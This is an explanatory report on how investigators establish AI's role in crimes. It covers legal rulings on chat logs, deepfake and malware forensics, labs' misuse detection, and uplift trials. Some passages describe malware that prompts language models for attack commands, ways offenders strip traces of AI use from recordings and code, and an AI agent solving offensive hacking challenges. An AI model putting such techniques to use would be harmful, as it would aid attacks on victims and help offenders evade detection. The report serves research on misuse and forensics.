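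Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein reasoned that people who are secretly recorded have a stronger claim to privacy than users who voluntarily give their words to a company. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the three protections he considered adequate: reducing the number of logs from billions to 20 million, removing personal details, and limiting by court order who may see the material.

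Editing conversations to remove identifying details may not hide who wrote them. Names are easy to delete, but a long conversation may also mention the writer's job, town and illness, which together can identify someone. Limiting who can read the logs probably protects users more than editing them does.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also concludes from the ruling that courts may prefer to make a company hand over the data, because the other side can't check the company's search of its own logs.

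### Are chats with an AI legally privileged?

Stein's view of privacy soon came up in a criminal case. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had no right to read them.

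Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), which he described as apparently the first US ruling on the question. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that was enough to defeat the claim. Citing Stein's ruling, he added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected users' conversations and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question, but Heppner's lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Heppner could not make the results privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

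The defense also relied on the *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had written these documents on his own initiative.

His point about confidentiality may be too broad. Email companies can also hand messages to the authorities, yet clients don't generally lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. The argument that Claude is not a lawyer is stronger, and it doesn't depend on any company's privacy policy.

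Other courts may rule differently. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court in the Eastern District of Michigan held that work product protection covered the ChatGPT use of someone acting without a lawyer in a civil suit, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because people without a lawyer have to do the lawyer's preparation themselves. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that Rakoff left open, including what happens when a lawyer tells a client to use AI, or when the tool isn't open to the public. Rakoff did suggest that a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's agent. A paid business account may not be enough to protect the chats, since Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also applies to some of those services.

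A suspect's chats after a crime can be as useful to investigators as those before it, because people may tell a chatbot what they did while asking how much trouble they are in. Conversations with a chatbot also have no general legal privilege, unlike those with a therapist. TechSpot reports that lawyers for four social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued the companies, saying their platforms had harmed him.

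### The Tumbler Ridge logs

In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, three groups wanted OpenAI's records: the victims' families and the province of British Columbia; a provincial regulator; and the public. They have had very different results so far.

British Columbia first asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history. In September 2026 its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). She said this while announcing that the province had sued OpenAI in California, where survivors and families were also suing.

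The logs then became part of the court file, and OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to keep them sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). US courts presume that the public may read what parties file, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley found it had none that outweighed public access. She called a request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the conversations.

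OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law in arguing for secrecy. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for it, and that the province opposed it. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems was a central issue in the case.

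She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days to meet and work out a narrow proposal for keeping those under seal. The exception is sensible, because publishing such advice could help the next attacker. The court and the parties can still examine the sealed conversations, but outsiders can't see the part of the log they would most need to judge whether ChatGPT gave practical help.

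The ruling's most far-reaching point may be about the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when companies that carry or store electronic communications may disclose them, and sets out how the government can compel them to. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not hold that it can never apply, and other judges may see better arguments. If they agree with her, labs will lose one of their main grounds for refusing to give users' chats to civil litigants. Police might also no longer be able to require labs to comply with preservation requests, because OpenAI honors these under section 2703(f) of the same Act. Labs could still honor them voluntarily.

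In a separate dispute in Canada, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents for an investigation connected to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). This is a little awkward for OpenAI because it is also invoking the province's privacy law in California. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a company can believe that a law protects its users and also that a regulator has asked for too much. The commissioner may have to wait for the court before getting the documents.

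### Should labs keep conversations for longer?

The best argument for longer retention is that some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. An attacker may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic gave this reason in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) when it began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, even for organizations that had zero data retention. By default, none of its staff could read the stored text. A small group of reviewers could open flagged material, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

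Many customers objected, especially banks, hospitals and law firms with their own confidentiality duties. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic relented within two weeks and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention until it had a replacement ready.

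Anthropic and OpenAI both address the detection problem by looking for patterns without letting their staff read the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which conversations can be stored in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software scans a rolling window of these conversations and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI's version works similarly, but OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each alert and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account.

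Labs may be able to detect misuse without keeping full conversations, but an investigator needs the actual words. If a thief used a bank's stolen login, the bank has the log and good reason to share it. If the customer is the offender, the suspect controls the evidence, and the lab may have little more than a category and a date.

Longer retention would also help investigators in slow cases, such as a fraud that victims discover after half a year. The main argument against it is that almost all the stored conversations would belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Each extra month of storage leaves more for hackers to steal and opposing lawyers to request. The rulings by Stein and Rakoff strengthen this argument, because both judges treated a company's collection and storage of users' chats as a reason to give those users less protection. A promise that only a few employees can read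 the logs protects users less if a judge can order the company to hand over 20 million of them.

A lab could keep only flagged chats for years, as Anthropic does for personal accounts. This is a good compromise for conversations that are obviously alarming. It works less well for an offender like Livelsberger, who asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Software that flagged every such question would also flag many people who had harmless reasons for asking.

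When an attack follows soon after the chats, police could gain more from acting quickly than from labs keeping everyone's conversations longer. A preservation request affects one account and needs no judge. Police could send one to each major lab as soon as they have a suspect's email address, before they know whether the suspect used AI. If nothing turns up, the hold expires, and it will have required only some storage and paperwork.

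## Can the product alone show that AI made it?

Police can't ask an AI lab to preserve records when they have no suspect and don't know which system, if any, the offender used. Often they have only the product, such as a voice recording, a video, a threatening letter or a malicious program. Examiners can sometimes show from the product alone that an AI system made it, but rarely who was using the system.

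### What examiners look for in recordings and videos

A *deepfake* is a recording, image or video generated or altered with AI to seem real. Some generators attach *provenance data*, a signed record of how the file was made, often in the Content Credentials format. Some hide a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the picture or sound that the developer's software can recognize. Either is good evidence that AI made the file. Finding neither means little, because many generators add no marks and screenshots remove provenance data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that labeling AI content this way could falsely reassure platforms' users about unlabeled content.

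Generators also leave statistical traces in the pixels or sound waves. These are usually too faint for a person to notice, but detection software can learn to recognize them from thousands of examples. People may notice other clues without software, such as shadows that point the wrong way, lips that don't match the words, or background noise that changes mid-sentence.

These detection methods work best on the source file, or the copy closest to it, because social media platforms compress uploads, which discards fine detail and adds new traces. Lin and colleagues compared political fakes from social media with fakes made in laboratories and found substantially different patterns, which they attribute partly to compression, filtering and re-encoding. If police can search a suspect's computer, they may find an unfinished version of the fake or the genuine clips used to make it, either of which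 would be stronger evidence than a statistical trace.

### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers often score detectors by *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50 percent.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. They tested nine published detectors, which had scored between 76 and 94 percent on an older collection of fakes. On the new videos, the scores fell to between 44 and 70 percent.

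Detectors also do poorly on fakes that have circulated publicly. Lin and colleagues tested 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, and the best academic or government detector scored 75 percent on the images and 74 percent on the videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on another collection from social media. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that compressing or enhancing an image could make detectors perform significantly worse.

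Shykula and colleagues also tested people, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second clips without sound. The participants recognized 76 percent of the real videos and 52.6 percent of the fakes. The researchers describe the second figure as barely above chance, which slightly understates how well the participants did. Someone who was guessing would call real and fake videos fake equally often, but the participants called 52.6 percent of the fakes fake and only 24 percent of the real videos.

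People and detection software failed on different videos. When the generator LTX 2.3 started from a frame of real footage, people called its videos fake only 25 percent of the time, about as often as they called real videos fake. Three detectors scored between 79 and 84 percent on the same videos. People did better with Grok Imagine, catching 77 percent of the fakes, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 percent. An examiner should therefore use both human reviewers and detectors.

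Training on newer videos can improve a detector greatly, but the improvement may not extend to every generator. After the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from a single recent generator, its score on Grok Imagine rose from 66.5 to 96.8 percent, while its score on Kling stayed at about 70 percent. Retraining on videos from a different generator lowered its average score. An examiner who doesn't know which generator made a video therefore can't tell which of these scores to expect.

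*VendorBench-100* (2026) recommends reporting the error rates for real and fake items separately. This matters because the two errors hurt different people. Missing a fake can ruin an innocent person, and calling a genuine recording fake can excuse a guilty one. Both rates are also necessary to work out how much a verdict is worth. With the students' figures, a verdict of "fake" is 0.526 / 0.24 ≈ 2.2 times as likely for a fake video as for a real one, so it multiplies the odds that the video is fake by 2.2:

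| Chance of a fake before the verdict | After "fake" | After "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |

A professional with the full recording, including sound, and the original file should do better than students shown five seconds of silent video. But any examiner's conclusion also depends on how likely it was, before the examination, that AI made the recording, and that estimate has to come from the other evidence in the case.

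### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 a recording spread on social media in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district temporarily removed him. In April police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Investigators alleged in charging documents that Darien had faked the recording to retaliate against Eiswert (Michigan Public, 2024).

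Some people had doubted the recording from the start because of what was said, not how it sounded. EDRM's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* quotes Burke, an official of the principals' union, who thought the remarks seemed scripted to defame the speaker and insult the community. But The Baltimore Banner reported that many current and former students believed Eiswert had made the remarks.

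Police gave the recording to two forensic analysts, who both found elements of AI-generated content, according to Good Morning America. CBS News reported that one of them, a professor under contract with the FBI, also concluded that a person had added background noise afterwards to make the recording more realistic. These findings are good evidence that AI produced at least part of the recording. They do not identify Darien as its maker, because anyone with a few samples of Eiswert's voice could have made the same file.

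The records did point to Darien. A detective subpoenaed Google for data on the email account that had distributed the recording. The internet address used to create the account led to Darien's grandmother, and the recovery phone number was registered to Darien. Police also said that he had searched for OpenAI tools on the school's network in December and January, and they linked him to a paid OpenAI account. Darien denied any involvement and told detectives that he didn't recognize the email address, according to FOP Lodge 4's *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal*, a repost of a newspaper report.

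The phone number and the internet address are strong evidence that Darien controlled the account, since a stranger trying to frame him would have needed his grandmother's internet connection as well as his number. They are weaker evidence that he made the recording. Police alleged that he had used chatbots from OpenAI and Microsoft's Bing, but those could at most have written the script. He would have needed a voice generator to imitate Eiswert's voice, and GZERO Media noted that it was unclear which one made the recording. Records from the company that ran the generator could have shown whether he used it.

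### The Arup video call

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in Hong Kong to fraudsters who posed as its managers. An employee received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer, joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues, and then made 15 transfers.

Police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that the victim was the only real person on the call. The fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real managers from YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. Police had not yet made any arrests. Arup later identified itself as the company and confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", but declined to give details, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant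 Arup £20m*.

These two statements are the main public evidence for one of the best-known deepfake crimes. The reports mention no saved copy of the call, no forensic analysis and no named tool. Arup also has some reason to favor the deepfake explanation, since falling for a new technology is less embarrassing than falling for an old trick. The police have no such motive, and they had access to evidence that outsiders don't, so the claim is probably true. But it is much harder to check than the Pikesville claim, because police there set out their evidence in charging documents.

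Chan also said the videos were pre-recorded and nobody in them interacted with the victim. The fraudsters may have generated the faces or put imitated voices over genuine footage, and Arup's phrase could describe either. Either way, the case is poor evidence that criminals could hold a live conversation using a false face.

### Signs of AI in a program

Examiners can often tell from a malicious program whether it calls an AI model while it runs, but it is much harder to tell whether a model helped write the program.

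To call a model on a company's servers, a program needs the model's name, a prompt and an *access key*, a code that identifies the customer's account. Programmers often write all three into the program, where an analyst can read them.

One program of this kind is PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's cyber response team calls LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator, but in the background it prompts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely available model accessed through the hosting service Hugging Face, for commands that collect documents and information about the computer. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model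 in a live operation.

The prompts inside PROMPTSTEAL show that it uses AI. But the model writes the commands during each run, so they are not in the program, and investigators need a computer's records to know exactly what happened on it. Police can also use an access key to identify which account to ask about. In this case the account may belong to another victim, because Google thinks the attackers probably stole their keys.

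Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne used embedded keys to hunt for such programs. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file to have antivirus programs check it. *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless and contained keys that had leaked, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is no sign of a crime.

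The two researchers also searched for embedded prompts and used language models to judge whether their purpose was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) or code that gives an attacker remote control. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reported that the program contained the address of a service that closed in late 2023, so it must have been written before then. But the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The Hacker News (2025) noted that it might have been a demonstration, or a tool that security staff used to test their own defenses.

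Coding style is weaker evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that criminals had planned a mass attack with a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The report expresses "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the program, but does not identify the model. The program contained many explanatory comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw.

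The invented score is the best of these clues, because models often make up plausible figures and a criminal has little reason to. Tidy code and helpful comments are weaker evidence, since many careful programmers produce them too. All of these clues bear on who wrote the program, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google argues that AI helped find the flaw because models are good at spotting this kind of logical error. That general argument makes AI's help plausible, but the claim deserves less confidence than the claim that AI wrote the code.

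Comments can be much better evidence when their content is odd. CANFAIL, another program used against Ukraine, contains comments saying that some blocks of code do nothing. Google thinks the attackers asked a model for useless code to disguise the program, and that the model added the comments. A person trying to disguise a program would be unlikely to label the useless code.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program contained fixed prompts and used a freely available OpenAI model to write scripts that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them. ESET said from the beginning that it considered the program a proof of concept, and that a function for destroying files seemed unfinished. Some reports were less careful, including one in Tom's Hardware with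 the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and other researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built a program called Ransomware 3.0 to show that a language model could carry out an entire ransomware attack. They uploaded it to VirusTotal, where ESET found it, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The program doesn't work outside a laboratory, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains.

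NYU Tandon says that ESET learned of the program's origin two days after the announcement. On 3 September, ESET added a correction to its article saying that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Later that month, SentinelOne presented MalTerminal, which was almost two years older.

ESET correctly found that the program called a model and could encrypt files. But the company had no evidence of a crime, and it wrongly inferred that criminals had made the program. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, so finding one there doesn't show who wrote it or whether it has harmed anyone. ESET could have looked for infected computers or ransom payments before announcing the discovery.

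### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks

A far larger claim had been circulating since April 2025. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security. They based this on 2,811 attacks, attributing 2,272 of them (80.83 percent) to "AI-enabled" groups.

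The authors presented the 2,811 as the recorded ransomware attacks of 2023 and 2024. But the number is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of the paper's tables:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 | 548 |
| Play | 340 | – |
| Akira | 314 | 314 |
| Medusa | 199 | – |
| BlackBasta | 189 | 189 |
| ALPHV | 155 | 155 |
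| Cactus | 93 | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 | 84 |
| Funksec | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

So the 80.83 percent appears to be the share of ten groups' attacks that eight of those groups carried out. It leaves out every other ransomware group and all of 2023, when LockBit alone carried out 1,151 attacks.

The paper had no evidence about individual attacks, so even a better total would not have supported its claim. It labeled some groups AI-enabled and then counted all their attacks as AI-driven. By that method, if a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, hundreds of its attacks could count as AI-driven. The labels were doubtful too. For Akira, the paper cited a web page claiming that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction and can't show that AI contributed to 314 attacks in 2024. Elsewhere the paper described WannaCry and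 NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered because the programs spread by themselves, as ordinary computer worms have done for decades.

The figure spread anyway. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security industry website in September, that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and called the data real-world and comprehensive.

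Security researchers criticized the paper after reading its method. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said its claim about them was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry outbreak, said he burst out laughing at the title. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points may be true, but the paper had claimed to have already measured AI use in ransomware.

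### How investigators can miss AI's role

Although the 80 percent figure has been discredited, the true share isn't necessarily small. Nobody knows what it is, partly because much of what AI contributes leaves no mark on the product. A criminal may use a chatbot to choose a victim, understand a foreign-language manual or find out why a program keeps crashing. The finished program then looks the same as if a colleague had helped.

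Offenders can also remove the marks. The comments in a program's source code normally disappear when the programmer converts it into the form that computers run. Playing a fake recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again can make its statistical traces harder to detect. Access keys are becoming less dependable as evidence. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that Google described in 2026, starts with a built-in key but can receive new ones from the attackers while it runs. A program that uses a model on the attacker's own machine may not need a key from any company.

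Written text gives examiners the least evidence. A threatening letter contains only a few hundred words, and its style doesn't prove whether AI wrote it, because many people write smooth, impersonal prose and anyone can ask a chatbot to add spelling mistakes. The best evidence is usually something the sender copied by mistake, such as the chatbot's offer to make the letter sound firmer.

Even a lab may be unable to find text that its own model wrote. Google saw propagandists ask its Gemini model for articles and other material, but had not found the output in circulation. The propagandists may never have published it, or may have published it without anyone recognizing it.

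## How can one tell what difference the AI made?

Investigators can sometimes prove that an offender used a chatbot, what it produced and that the offender relied on its output. They still have to estimate what the offender would have done without the chatbot, because no log records that.

### Compared with what?

To put a number on uplift, researchers take the chance that an attempt succeeds with an AI system and subtract the chance that it succeeds with the next best means. They can do the same for the scale of the harm or the speed of an attack. The answer depends heavily on what the next best means is. In this invented example, an offender has a 15 percent chance of success with a chatbot:

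| Next best means | Chance of success without the chatbot | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the offender already knows | 2% | 13 points |
| A search engine | 10% | 5 points |
| Another company's chatbot | 14% | 1 point |
| A skilled accomplice | 25% | –10 points |

In the last row the uplift is negative, because the offender would have done better to ask the accomplice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

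*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with public tools such as a search engine. That is a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI implied the same baseline after the Las Vegas explosion, when it said that the information ChatGPT gave was already public. For a single offender, though, the right baseline is whatever that person would have turned to without AI, because someone who doesn't know what to search for may not find a fact even if it is online.

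When the baseline is another chatbot, and ten labs' chatbots would all have given the same answer, each lab can truthfully say that its own made no difference, even if the offender would have struggled without any chatbot. Comparing a chatbot with its rivals measures what one lab could have prevented by refusing, while comparing it with a world without chatbots measures what the technology contributed. Both are worth knowing, but people who argue about a case often have different comparisons in mind.

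### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases the company disrupted, describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This approach suits cyberattacks, where a criminal group would often have attacked someone even without AI and the question is how many victims it would have reached.

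Speed is the easiest of the three to measure because logs contain timestamps. In one of the cases, an intruder went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That is fast, but measuring uplift requires comparing it with a similar attack carried out without AI. The best comparison would be the same group's earlier attacks on similar targets.

To measure an attack's scale, investigators can count victims, stolen records or money, preferably per attacker, since a group's totals may rise simply because it recruited more people. The choice of target also affects scale. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI may have helped a great deal, but any attacker who gets into such a provider can reach many victims at once.

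Depth is harder to define, since it could mean how far the attackers got into a network or how specialized their work was. To measure it, investigators need to know what the attackers could do without AI, perhaps from their older programs or from questions they asked on forums. Anthropic warns that a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, and by the same reasoning it is no longer a reliable sign of the attackers' skill. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they infer from heavy AI use that an attacker was unskilled, and then credit the AI with all the skill in the attack.

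### Trials in the laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift more directly by recruiting similar people, giving AI to a random half of them and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

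Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was so uninformative on this point because hardly anyone succeeded. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biology experts and practiced forecasters to predict the results beforehand, as part of *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

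The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, but it may provide none. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

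These numbers apply to mid-2025 models used as chatbots by beginners with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The baseline was also a little artificial, because the researchers blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show and didn't let anyone ask another person for help. A lab would be misusing this trial if it cited it today to show that its newest model had made no difference to a crime.

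Benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to the trial's outcome. OpenAI's o3, one of the models used, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. But beginners often couldn't get the right advice out of a model or recognize a wrong answer.

AI has helped beginners more with work they do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got more than 17 percent of the answers right, against about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5. On one set of long written questions, AI made no clear difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies,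 suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work, and that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied plans instead of laboratory work. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group used AI from the start. Another wrote a plan without AI on the first day and used AI to revise it on the second. This design let the researchers separate AI's help with creating a plan from its help with improving one.

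That distinction is useful in investigations, since some offenders come to a chatbot with a plan and others with only a grievance. But the measured improvement may not all be due to AI, because people who get a second day may improve their plans without it, and the group without AI didn't come back for a second day. Although AI-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's instructions, the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. So a dangerous-looking answer in a log isn't enough on its own to establish uplift.

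### How quickly a result goes out of date

The research institute RAND ran a similar trial on hacking for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a series of simulated break-ins and let half of them use AI. On the easiest break-in, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Most of the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder break-ins, with or without AI.

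Four weeks after RAND published that trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running newer models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when programs stalled.

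The second study had no control group of people, so it wasn't strictly an uplift trial. The targets also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. Even so, the old estimate is obsolete for these challenges. A beginner who would almost certainly have failed with a chatbot from August 2025 could now succeed by installing an agent. Anyone applying a trial's results to a real case should first check that the offender used a comparable model in a comparable way.

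### From an average to one offender

Even a perfect trial measures an average over many people, most of whom may have failed, but an investigator usually wants to know about one person who succeeded. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013, written in 2000) studies the *probability of necessity* (PN), the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred.

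Let *p1* be the success rate with AI and *p0* the success rate without it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, then:

max(0, 1 − *p0*/*p1*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *p0*)/*p1*)

In the first table's search engine comparison, *p1* = 0.15 and *p0* = 0.10, so out of 1,000 offenders, 150 would succeed with AI and 100 with a search engine. Even if all of those 100 are among the 150, the other 50 would succeed only because of AI. The lower bound on the probability that AI was necessary for a given success is therefore 50/150, or one third.

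One third is the exact answer if AI never prevents a success, because everyone who could succeed with a search engine would then also succeed with AI. If AI misleads some of those people and they fail, more of the 150 successes must come from people who needed AI, so the answer is higher than one third. The upper bound is 1, because in the extreme case all 100 people who could succeed with a search engine fail with AI, and all 150 successes depend on it.

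The same formula can be applied to the trials:

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Lowest PN | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 15% | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 20% | 65% |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Biology questions at a computer | 17% | 5% | 71% | 100% |

These bounds treat the measured rates as exact. Allowing for chance would widen them, and for growing cells the lower bound could easily be zero.

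The lower bound exceeds one half only when AI more than doubles the success rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a criterion for responsibility. But a smaller increase doesn't show that AI was probably unnecessary. In the cell-growing task, AI raised the success rate by only a quarter, yet the probability that a successful participant needed it could be as high as 65 percent.

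### Why offenders don't fit the formula

The bounds assume that AI users and non-users would have done equally well under the same conditions. A randomized trial ensures this, apart from chance differences, but offenders choose for themselves whether to use AI. A beginner may turn to a chatbot because nothing else has worked, so their chance of success without it is far below average. A careful planner may use a chatbot along with every other source, and would probably have succeeded anyway.

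Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much such choices can matter. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who had to take the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who had to go without it. If the drug never prevents a death, these rates imply a 12.5 percent chance that a patient who took it and died would have survived without it.

Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 users died, as did 28 of the 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug. The probability of necessity is then 100 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

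To repeat this calculation for AI and bombings, someone would need to know how often people attempt bombings with and without AI, and how often those attempts fail. Nobody has such figures, because many failed plots never come to light.

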